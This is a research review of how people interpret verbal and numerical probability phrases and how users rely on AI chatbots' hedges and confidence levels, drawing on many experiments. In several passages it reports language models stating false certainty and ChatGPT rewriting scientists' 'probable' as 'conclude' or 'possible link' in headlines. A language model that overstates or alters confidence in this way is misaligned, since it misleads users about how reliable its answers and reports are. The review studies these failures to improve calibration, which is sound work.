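Tact can also reverse the effect of severity. Dhami and Mandel cite research on exchanges between two people in which listeners judged severe events to be less probable than milder ones. This is compatible with the opposite result from experiments that hold the phrase constant, where listeners who suspect tact raise their estimates. Speakers who choose their own words may soften them so much for severe events that listeners don't fully correct for it.

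These findings mean that a hedge is ambiguous when an error would matter most. If a chatbot tells a user that a mole "could possibly be melanoma", the user may take "possibly" as real doubt and feel reassured, or as tact and become alarmed, though the model's confidence may be the same in either case.

How desirable an outcome is affects how people interpret phrases about its chances, even when tact plays no part. In research on intelligence analysis that Dhami and Mandel review, people gave higher numbers to phrases for low chances when the phrases described a failure than when they described a success, and lower numbers to phrases for high chances. The phrases were therefore closer together, and harder to tell apart, when they described failure.

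### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

A speaker can be uncertain because they lack knowledge or because the outcome is not yet determined. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, illustrate the first kind with a coin that someone has flipped and covered before anyone has seen how it landed. Before the flip, the outcome was not yet determined. Most questions with a single factual answer resemble the covered coin, because someone knows the answer or could find it out.

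The grammatical subject of a hedge can suggest which kind of uncertainty is meant. "I am uncertain" puts the uncertainty in the speaker, while "it is uncertain" puts it in the world. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) asked 131 students at a Norwegian university which wording sounded more natural for ten statements. The students chose "I am" 88% of the time for facts anyone could look up, such as whether Toulouse is in France, 64% of the time for predictable future events, and 37% of the time for matters nobody can know for certain, such as whether Robin Hood really lived.

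This is a reason for a chatbot to say "I'm not certain" rather than "It is uncertain" when the answer is known but the model may have it wrong. A user who reads "It is uncertain whether these two drugs interact" could conclude that pharmacologists don't know and that looking it up would be pointless.

Listeners also draw other conclusions from the choice. In a second experiment, Juanchich and colleagues showed 256 French speakers three football predictions by a randomly chosen fan named Leo, worded with either "I am" or "it is". On a scale from 0 (certain that the team will not win) to 10 (certain that it will), participants rated "very uncertain" at 3.2, "not certain" at 4.3 and "almost certain" at 7.7. Using "I am" or "it is" made no difference to these ratings. But participants found the "it is" predictions more informative and thought those predictions relied more on statistics. For the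 two more confident phrases, they also thought Leo knew more about the teams when he used "it is".

The speaker's expertise can reverse this preference. In another experiment, with 81 psychology students, the speaker was either a keen follower of the league or someone who had watched a few matches five years earlier. Students judged the expert more knowledgeable when he said "I am", and the novice more knowledgeable when he said "it is". An expert's own judgment has some value, whereas a novice needs outside evidence. The sample was small, but Juanchich and colleagues cite a similar result from 1997, when most people preferred to follow a professor's forecast if it used "I" and an undergraduate's if it was impersonal. The effect of a chatbot's "I" may therefore depend on whether users regard it as an expert, if they treat it like a human speaker at all.

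The choice of grammatical subject also affects the numbers people use. In experiments that Løhre and Teigen published in 2016, people who said "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race would say "it is 60% certain" for the same event. Listeners likewise wanted a doctor to be about 69% certain before advising a patient to take a new treatment if the doctor spoke in the first person, but only 60% if the wording was impersonal. The two differences roughly cancel out when people talk to each other, but they would not if a model used the same percentage in both kinds of sentence.

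Researchers disagree about what the grammatical subject conveys. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, argue that "I" marks a statement as subjective but does not indicate whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from chance. In their tests, people rated sentences with "I" as more subjective, but "I" did not affect whether the speaker seemed to reason from the particular case or from past frequencies. Juanchich and colleagues object that some of the "I" sentences contained an extra "I think", which could have changed the probability people understood. They add that their Norwegian students chose "I am" mostly for established facts, which are the least subjective items on the list.

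Their results do not fit either account perfectly. In another of their experiments, with 212 participants, people were about as likely to choose "I am" for a roll of a die as for the risks of a drug, although a die is a standard example of chance in the world. Participants also copied the grammatical subject used by the person they were answering between 55% and 77% of the time. A user cannot infer much about the source of someone's uncertainty from a pronoun that may only be copied from the question.

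People also judge the two forms differently when the speaker has to act. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) asked 259 participants about leaders who chose between two options, such as innovation projects. Before choosing, the leaders either said which option had more promise or admitted that they didn't know. Participants preferred leaders who said "it is uncertain" to those who said "I am uncertain", but they accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason for postponing the choice to gather more information. Similarly, "I'm not certain" may suit a language model's answer when the user still has time to check it.

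### Is directionality a flaw or useful advice?

Dhami and Mandel consider directionality a source of bias. A speaker who chooses "some possibility" over "quite uncertain" can steer a decision without stating or defending a recommendation, so listeners may be less well informed and even manipulated. Dhami and Mandel cite experiments on climate risks in which positive phrases led people to take more precautions, including unnecessary ones, than negative phrases did.

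Teigen takes the opposite view, that words can be more useful than numbers because they also convey the speaker's attitude. The migraine participants given only a number were divided, whereas those given a phrase leaned clearly one way. The speaker's attitude may be exactly what a patient needs to hear if the speaker is a doctor who knows the treatment's side effects and the patient's history.

Collins and Mandel had 601 people read a financial adviser's forecast about a stock and rate how clearly it communicated a probability and, separately, a recommendation. Participants found the recommendation clearer than the probability when the adviser said a large rise was "unlikely", but found the probability clearer when the adviser gave a 25% chance. After learning what happened to the stock, they gave the adviser more credit if the implied advice had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel accounted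 for this, the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome was barely related to the credit.

The scenario may exaggerate how often people hear advice in a forecast, because the question about clarity implied that the adviser had made a recommendation. Still, Collins and Mandel sensibly conclude that experts should give the forecast as a number and present any advice separately, with reasons.

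The disagreement is partly about whether the speaker is in a position to advise. Good advice also has to reflect how bad a mistake would be, and a chatbot often lacks that information. A 35% chance that a mushroom is edible calls for very different behaviour from a 35% chance that a restaurant is open, but a model that uses "there's some possibility" for both will encourage people to act in both cases.

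Stating a chance in words without implying advice is difficult. Dhami and Mandel discuss a proposal to use only positive phrases in official scales, but note that these phrases can bias decisions too. Negative phrases can bias them in the opposite direction. Teigen's lecture cites recent work by Juanchich and colleagues in which people tended to disregard climate outcomes described as "unlikely" and paid more attention to those described as having "a low probability". Teigen suggests alternating between the positive and negative perspectives. A model could write "It's probably velocity, but there's some chance that it's kinetic energy", which gives the user a reason to accept the answer and a specific alternative to check.

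## Would numbers work better than words?

A model that is 70% confident could write "70%" so that the user would not have to guess what number "probably" stands for. Many researchers recommend numbers for this reason, but people often prefer words when they describe their own uncertainty. In most of the older experiments, people made about equally good decisions whether they received words or numbers.

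### The arguments for each format

Numbers are easier to check than words. Anyone can count how many of a model's "80% sure" answers are right, but to check its "fairly sure" answers, people must first agree on what the phrase means. Numbers also allow finer distinctions.

Wallsten and Budescu describe a 1993 survey of 442 students in which 70% preferred to receive chances as numbers, which they found more precise. But 65% preferred to use words when telling others, because words were more natural, more personal and easier. About a third held both preferences.

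Speakers also worry that a number suggests more precision than they have. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts put a score beside each phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some resisted at first because readers might take the scores for scientific measurements, but they got used to it. Speakers also have a self-interested reason to prefer words, since research cited in *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) suggests that vague phrases help them stay credible after a wrong forecast.

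The worry about precision applies less to a language model, because its internal confidence can already be a number. A range such as "60% to 80%" also shows how rough the estimate is.

In the 1980s the psychologist Zimmer argued that people reason better about uncertainty in words than in numbers, because everyday language for uncertainty is much older than probability theory. Wallsten, Budescu and their colleagues repeated his experiments with tighter controls and found that verbal and numerical judgments were about equally accurate. When people rated their confidence in factual statements, they were somewhat more overconfident when they used words than when they used numbers.

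Numbers can be ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues point out that a listener can take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed even about what a confidence percentage measured. Some thought it was the chance that the response was right, while others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate or that came from its source. Several switched between meanings within one interview. "85% confident" is therefore less clear than "there is an 85% chance that this answer is right".

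### Official scales

Some organisations keep the words but give them official numerical meanings. The US National Weather Service has used "slight chance" for a 10% or 20% probability of rain, "chance" for 30% to 50%, and "likely" for 60% or 70%. Wallsten and Budescu report that forecasters trained on this scale did not apply it consistently to other subjects. On average, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was a sprain to mean 39%, but a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%.

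In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people what numbers these phrases conveyed in sentences from the 2007 report. One group saw only the sentences, another could also consult the IPCC's definitions, and a third saw the official numbers beside each phrase. Even people who could consult the definitions gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers beside each phrase brought estimates closer to the official meaning.

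Agreement with the scale was still poor in later studies by the same team. In a 2012 study summarised by Wintle and colleagues, participants' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with the phrase alone, 19% with access to the scale, and 30% with numbers beside the phrase. The average estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", which is the right order but gives readers little reason to treat the two kinds of statement differently. In an international study from 2014, agreement was 27% with a link to the scale, which participants opened about one time in eight, and 40% with numbers in the text. Budescu (2016), in a note for an IPCC meeting on communication, reported regressive estimates (pulled toward 50%) in every sample.

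The IPCC scale is itself confusing, because "likely" officially means anything above 66%, which includes the range for "very likely". Wintle and colleagues tested a US intelligence scale whose ranges do not overlap. Their 924 participants, just over half of them from Australia, read eight sentences from intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "likely" (55–80%) or "very likely" (80–95%). For each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. Each participant saw one of four formats.

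| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range pops up under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The researchers calculated overlap by dividing the part shared by the two ranges by the total span they covered. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% shared 10 points with the official range out of a span of 19, or 53%. This method can give precise answers low scores. A participant who answered 10% to 15% would score only 33%, despite staying entirely inside the official range. The second column is therefore easier to interpret, and the brackets also do better there.

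The link and the pop-up did little partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of participants with the link ever clicked it, and those who did opened the scale for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used them at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. A help page explaining what a chatbot means by "likely" would probably do little good because people would ignore it too.

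When the range was printed next to the phrase, 18% of best estimates still fell outside it. No group saw the range without the phrase, so the experiment can't show whether the words added anything to the numbers.

Ho and colleagues instead fitted the scale to the readers. They took American participants' estimates from the 2014 climate study and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their average membership curves crossed. They then checked how often British and Australian participants' best estimates fell inside the new ranges.

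| Phrase | IPCC scale | Scale built from readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

Agreement rose from 27% to 50% in the British sample and from 25% to 45% in the Australian one. For intelligence phrases, a scale built from Canadian analysts' ratings matched British analysts' interpretations 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the official British one. The two official scales also contradicted each other, with "unlikely" meaning 20% to 45% in the American scale and 15% to 20% in the British one.

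Some of the improvement comes from wider ranges, which are easier to match. If every phrase covered 0% to 100%, agreement would be perfect but the phrases would be useless. The new climate scale also lets a writer call something with a 45% chance "likely", even though it will probably not happen. A chatbot that followed this scale could call answers "likely" to be correct when more than half of them are wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend a separate scale for each field, and suggest combining phrases with numbers when the evidence is too weak for numbers alone.

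### Do words lead to worse decisions?

Readers can misjudge the number a phrase stands for and still make a good decision. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, called for more research on whether different formats lead to different decisions. Psychologists had already tested this with gambles.

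Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) had people bid for lotteries in one experiment and rate how attractive the lotteries were in another. The chances appeared as numbers, graphics or words the participants had supplied earlier. According to Wallsten and Budescu's review, participants won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words. The bids and ratings were almost identical across the formats.

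This small loss doesn't reflect disagreement between people about what words mean, since the participants were interpreting their own words. A 1990 experiment allowed for that disagreement by having one person see a wheel of chance and describe the odds to another, who then bid. The average bids and expected winnings were the same whether the description used words or numbers. Later experiments had similar results, with one exception. In that experiment, people estimated how many times out of 100 an event would happen, and they did worse with words when there were four possible outcomes but not when there were two.

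Individual users can make mistakes that don't show up in an average. Suppose a model uses "likely" for 75%, and two users each require at least 70% before they accept an answer. If they see the number, both accept. If one takes "likely" to mean 60% and the other takes it to mean 90%, the average is still 75%, but the first user now rejects the answer. Wallsten and Budescu note that decisions varied somewhat more when people received words than when they received numbers.

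The format also affected what people paid attention to. In experiments from 1994, participants ranked gambles in which the larger prizes had the smaller chances. They tended to rank the gambles by prize when the chances were given in words, and by the chances themselves when those were given in numbers. Overall success was the same for both formats because the researchers had designed half of the sets to reward attention to prizes and half to reward attention to chances. Decisions outside the laboratory are not balanced this way. If chatbot users behave like the participants, they may give a verbal hedge too little weight when they badly want the answer to be true, for example when a chatbot tells them they "probably" qualify for a large refund.

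More recent evidence is less favourable to words. Bodenberger and Thommes gave 200 people in Britain a lottery ticket in each of five rounds, worth 200 pence if it won. One group read the chance of winning as a number and the other as an IPCC phrase, such as "likely" instead of 75%. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. The computer then made a random offer, and the ticket sold for that amount if it exceeded their price, so participants did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them. For medium and high chances, people set significantly lower prices when they read words, even if they translated the phrases into the intended numbers.

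Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the difference to ambiguity aversion, people's tendency to prefer a known risk to one with unclear odds. A reader who guesses that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure of the guess. Ambiguity aversion doesn't explain why bids were equal in the 1990 experiment, where the words also came from someone else. If the effect does extend to chatbots, users will reject more answers marked "likely" than answers marked "75%", whether those answers are right or wrong. Numbers would then make users' criterion less strict without improving their discrimination.

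### Words and numbers from language models

A number is only useful if the model can produce a sensible one. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), researchers gave a model scenarios that called for uncertainty. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, but in 80% when it gave a numerical rating. This was because it tended to choose 5, the rating for "certain", whatever the scenario, so a user who saw only the ratings would have learned almost nothing.

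Training can remove this disadvantage. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compared models trained to state their internal confidence in words or in numbers. On three sets of factual questions, the numerical version scored 0.78 to 0.81 for faithful uncertainty and the verbal version scored 0.76 to 0.78. This small lead may come from the scoring method, which can compare numbers directly with the model's confidence but has to convert words to numbers first.

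Models may also understand the words differently from their users. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models to put a number on each of 11 probability expressions. The models tended to give higher numbers than people do, and the gap was largest for "possible". If a model chooses its hedges the same way, users will take them to express less confidence than the model intended.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues for words on the practical ground that users do not normally ask a chatbot for a confidence score. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. But a developer can show a score even if the user doesn't ask for one.

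Few experiments have compared how many right and wrong answers people accept when a language model's confidence is given in words and when it is given in numbers. Warren and colleagues came close with an experiment on 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers scripted a right and a wrong version of each answer, so the results do not depend on any particular model's error rate. Some participants saw a label for high or low confidence, either as plain text or in a speech bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" with source icons.

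Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Expressing confidence as a percentage rather than in words made no significant difference to these ratings, or to how well people told right answers from wrong ones. This may be surprising, because the high and low percentages were 55 points apart, while the wording was only a vague sentence about experts.

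People trusted answers with percentages less than answers in any other format, including sources only and no indicator, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels. The difference in trust was small, and lower trust is not necessarily a drawback if the answer is wrong.

The study did not isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers, because the sentences described agreement among sources and came with icons. Confidence was also unrelated to whether the answer was right, so participants could not have used it to find errors in any format. They also rated the answers without having to accept or reject them, so the ratings don't show how they would act. For example, a rating of 3.6 for a drug dose could come from someone who would take the dose or call a pharmacist first.

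## How do people treat hedges that come from an AI?

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study only rated chatbot answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had participants choose between using an AI's answer and looking the answer up themselves. The researchers took the confidence phrases from the replies of nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. They scripted the answers, so the results do not depend on how often those models were wrong.

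### Decisions based on the wording alone

In the first experiment, 25 people in the United States each saw 106 questions about the capitals of countries such as Palau. The researchers chose countries whose capitals were hardest for players of an online quiz to name, so that few participants would know the answers. An imaginary AI called Marvin replied to each question, but participants saw only the start of its reply, such as "I think it's...", so they had little besides the wording to judge it by. They then chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later.

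Participants relied on 89% of strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 9.5% of hedges. They were divided over the phrases in between.

| Start of the reply | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It could be | 8% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| It's very likely it's | 56% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
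| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I know it's | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 25 people, so one person's choice moves it by four points, and "likely" probably came out above "very likely" by chance. The gap between "likely" and "probable" is harder to attribute to chance, although people assign the two words almost the same number. The stilted phrasing of "It is probable it's" may have put participants off. A developer who chose phrases by their average numbers would not have predicted this gap.

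The 9.5% for hedges is probably lower than it would be in everyday use. Nearly all the hedges combined an admission of doubt with "maybe", and the researchers did not test the milder "I'm not sure, but it's". Participants also lost nothing by looking the answer up, whereas someone in a hurry might accept a hedged answer that these participants rejected.

### Plain statements sound certain

Users' high reliance on plain statements matters in practice because the models of 2023 rarely added a confidence phrase unless a user asked for one. People seem to assume that a speaker with doubts would mention them. If so, a wrong answer without a hedge misleads users almost as much as one that begins "I'm sure". Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that models hedge without being asked and save plain statements for high-confidence answers.

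Poelitz and colleagues found similar trust in ordinary wording using recorded messages from a real AI. Participants who could not see the puzzle board and read only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones.

Strengtheners such as "I'm sure" increased reliance by only three percentage points over plain statements. Adding one therefore does little to increase reliance on a right answer, and it is risky if the answer is wrong.

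### Fifty rounds with feedback

Zhou and colleagues turned the task into a 50-round game to find out what happens when users discover errors. Participants now saw Marvin's whole answer, decided whether to rely on it, and got feedback on their decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead.

Looking up an answer earns zero points, while relying on one that has a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so the best strategy is to rely on an answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so relying on all of them also earned zero points. Participants could do better only by telling the right answers from the wrong ones. To keep the wrong answers consistent, the researchers always used the country's largest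 city other than the capital.

One group of 25 participants played with accurate wording, in which every right answer had a strengthener and every wrong answer had a hedge. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of strengthened answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Overall, 97% of their decisions were good, meaning they relied on a right answer or looked up a wrong one.

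A second group saw five wrong answers that contained strengtheners, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", during the first 20 rounds. The wording was accurate for the remaining 30 rounds. They made good decisions 76% of the time in the early rounds, which rose to only 86% afterwards.

The early score was close to the best that participants could get from the wording alone. Two thirds of the strengthened answers in those rounds were right, which implies that ten were right and five were wrong, and that the other five answers were hedged and all wrong. Accepting every strengthened answer and rejecting every hedged one would have given 15 good decisions out of 20, or 75%. The lasting harm appears in the later rounds, when the same rule would have given a perfect score but participants fell 14 points short.

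For a third group, Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds, as in "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila". These participants did worse at first, with 66% good decisions, but reached 98% in the later rounds.

### Why false certainty does lasting harm

Zhou and colleagues suggest that users form an impression of an AI early on and find it hard to revise if the AI was overconfident. They don't test why users recover more easily from underconfidence, but there are two likely reasons in the game. Participants lost a point to a false strengthener, such as "I'm sure" before a wrong answer, but with a misplaced hedge they only missed the chance to win one, and people usually mind losses more. The errors also differ in what they reveal about Marvin. If Marvin says "Maybe it's Port Vila" and Port Vila is right, the feedback doesn't show that Marvin is unreliable.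 But "I'm sure it's Luganville" is a claim about Marvin's own knowledge, which one wrong answer is enough to discredit.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that misuse of strengtheners made people misread hedges too. In the overconfident game, participants relied on 9% of the hedged answers, although all of them were wrong. The researchers compare this with 3% in their "control setting". They presumably mean the game with accurate wording, because the figure in the first experiment was 9.5%.

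A simpler explanation is that the participants failed to learn. The 9% is close to the 7% and 9.5% for people with little or no experience of Marvin. Participants in the accurate game learned that a hedged answer was always wrong, while those who had seen false strengtheners may have stopped looking for a pattern in the wording. Under either explanation, the hedges became somewhat less useful even though Marvin had used them correctly throughout.

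The researchers compared the games using groups of 25 Americans whose pay did not depend on their scores. They also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who were not trying. This may have excluded some who tried but could not learn the pattern, which would inflate the scores.

The biggest limitation is that the wording in the accurate game was an artificially perfect signal, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 1. The participants also knew too little about the capitals to be distracted by their own opinions. The 97% therefore shows that people can follow verbal hedges when the hedges are perfectly reliable, but not how they would do with a real model, which hedges some right answers and states some wrong ones plainly.

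### The same problem with percentages

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had already run a similar experiment with numerical confidence. For each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment before learning the result. The questions had fictional premises because participants in earlier trials had looked up the answers to real ones.

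The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so the ranges overlapped only between 45% and 55%. The best rule is to accept any answer with at least 45% confidence, which judges about 91% of answers correctly. Participants who saw only such answers came close, at 89%, and bet an average of 7 cents.

Another group saw five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence after the first ten questions. They bet 5 cents on average and judged correctly 78% of the time. The researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers to see how many it takes to do lasting damage. By the last 20 questions, participants had seen at least 20 normal questions since the last misleading answer.

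| Confidently wrong answers | Correct judgments in the last 20 questions | Average bet in the last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 88% | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 82% | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 90% | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | 86% | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | 84% | 5.8 cents |

Bets stayed about a fifth lower after five false answers, but the accuracy of participants' judgments had almost recovered. The loss of accuracy varied without a clear pattern, so it is less certain than the loss of trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgments, including judgments that the AI was wrong. A small bet could therefore also mean that participants no longer felt able to interpret the AI's confidence.

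Underconfidence did more harm here than in the game with words. Participants who saw five right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence later won about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after false certainty and 5.2 cents with no misleading answers. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw false certainty, but the two errors reduced winnings by almost the same amount.

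Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the researchers mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong in only one of them, bets fell by 0.9 cents in that topic and by 0.5 cents in the other. Users may therefore trust a chatbot's cooking advice less after it confidently invents a legal case.

In Li and Steyvers' experiment, however, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI. Participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but only 19% by the last ten rounds, while they accepted 92% of the right ones. The AI exaggerated consistently, so a right answer still tended to have a higher score than a wrong one, and users only had to require a higher score before accepting an answer. Marvin's false strengtheners were worded like the true ones, so requiring stronger wording could not separate them. Nobody told the participants when Marvin's wording became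 accurate again, and they could find out only by taking the risk of trusting it.

Chatbot users are in a harder position than any of these participants because they often don't learn whether an answer was right. Someone who stops relying on confident answers may never discover that the model has improved.

### The rest of the assistant's vocabulary

The meaning of a moderate phrase depends on what else the assistant says. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 50 people two AI agents' replies to the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" in 20 replies. In the other ten, one agent used strengtheners and the other used hedges. Participants never saw the answers, as in the first experiment with Marvin.

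People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% of the time when the hesitant agent did. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, also a 5-point gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's", the gap was 20 points. This phrase was less certain than the confident agent's usual language but as certain as the hesitant agent ever sounded. This pattern fits the proposal that listeners interpret a phrase by its rank in the speaker's own vocabulary.

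The finding makes it harder to calibrate phrases one by one. A developer might test "I think it's" and find that users accept answers with that phrase about as often as those answers are right. If a later version of the model says "I'm certain" more often, users may accept the "I think it's" answers less often, although the phrase's meaning and the answers' accuracy have not changed.

Participants nevertheless preferred the confident agent overall, though they had no evidence that its answers were better. They rated its competence at 3.35 out of 5 and the hesitant agent's at 2.45, and 74% were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with 40% for the hesitant one. A company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore have a reason to remove even well-placed hedges.

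### Manner and subject

In another of the *Rel-A.I.* experiments, one agent began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". Participants rated this agent as much warmer, but greetings raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between users who thought the friendly agent more competent and those who thought it less competent. This correlation doesn't show that a greeting can raise reliance by 30%, since people who already think well of AI may both rely on it more and rate it more highly.

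The subject of the question made a larger difference. The researchers gave 50 other participants questions in five subjects and used the same kinds of confidence phrases in each.

| Subject | Strengtheners | Moderate phrases | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90% | 59% | 15% |
| Abstract algebra | 87% | 60% | 12% |
| Philosophy | 89% | 53% | 6% |
| World religions | 84% | 51% | 7% |
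| Law | 83% | 50% | 7% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculating. Another possibility is that participants expected to have more trouble checking the mathematics themselves, since it is easier to look up a term from Jainism than to find out whether a particular polynomial meets a technical condition.

People relied on hedged answers about twice as much in mathematics as in the other subjects, but reliance was low in every subject. The phrase affected users' responses far more than the subject did. None of these experiments contained right and wrong answers for participants to tell apart, so they show how context shifts people's criterion for relying on an answer but don't measure discrimination.

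### Hedges in other languages

A phrase that an English speaker takes as a warning may sound merely polite in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) collected phrases from GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They tested how people responded to them in each language except Mandarin, in which the models produced too few hedges.

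Forty-five participants spoke English and French, 45 spoke English and German, and 45 spoke English and Japanese. Each answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, again seeing only the start of the AI's reply. Comparing the same people in two languages removes much of the variation between individuals.

On average, participants relied on strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% in the earlier experiment, so these percentages depend on the participants and the phrases chosen. People relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners, so it was not just one group of 25 Americans who tended to hear plain statements as certain.

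Japanese hedges had less effect than English ones on the same people. Rathi and colleagues connect this with Japanese conversation, in which speakers hedge so often that a hedge may be a weak sign of how much they know. But participants relied more on answers in Japanese for every kind of confidence phrase, including expressions of certainty. They may have been more willing to rely on any answer in Japanese, as well as less sensitive to hedges.

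The choice of phrases may also explain part of the gap. People who reported advanced proficiency in each language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases in that language sounded, and the researchers grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in Japanese meant "I think it's X" or "it's probably X", while those in English were closer to "it could be X". In the English experiment with Marvin, 44% of participants relied on "I think it's" but only 8% on "It could be". If the phrases in the bilingual test differed in the same way, some of the extra reliance came from milder hedges. Either way, a developer who translates an English hedge word for word can't count on users responding the same way.

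Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that a strengthened answer is both wrong and relied on by multiplying people's reliance on strengtheners by the share of strengthened answers that the model got wrong. For GPT-4o, this was 66% × 11% = 7% in English and 79% × 15% = 12% in Japanese. The error rates come from a 2024 model on a set of exam questions, so they would differ for a current one. The calculation also assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which is plausible only when they know nothing about the subject.

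### When an AI passes on someone else's hedge

Chatbots also summarise what other people have written, including how sure those people were. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether people and models could judge a speaker's confidence without mixing in their own opinion. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The participants couldn't know anything about the boss, so they had to base their estimates on the phrase "it is likely".

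Ten language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, answered the same kind of question. The researchers scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number, to the nearest five percentage points. Individual people scored 17.6% on average, and always giving the most common human answer would have scored 27.6%. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people, with Gemini the highest at 25.4%. This score rewards repeating a few typical numbers, which the models tended to do, while people's answers were scattered. The higher scores therefore do not mean that the models understood the phrases better than people do.

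The models did worse when the sentence contained a fact they could check against what they learned in training, such as the capital of Peru. The six best-scoring models rated the same phrase 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was nearly 50 points. People's ratings changed much less, which suggests that they can distinguish a speaker's confidence from their own when a question clearly asks them to.

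A model may change a hedge without the user knowing. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two short passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". One conclusion was that humans are the main cause of climate change, and ChatGPT's headline said that scientists "conclude" this. The other was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, and the headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Both headlines misreport how sure the scientists in the passages were, though many readers would welcome the second because the vaccine claim is false. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell whether the doubt came from the scientists or from the model.

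*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked probability phrases in the same order as people. The study presented each phrase on its own, without a statement, so it cannot show whether newer models' own beliefs still affect how they interpret what another speaker means.

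## Do hedges help when they are unrelated to correctness?

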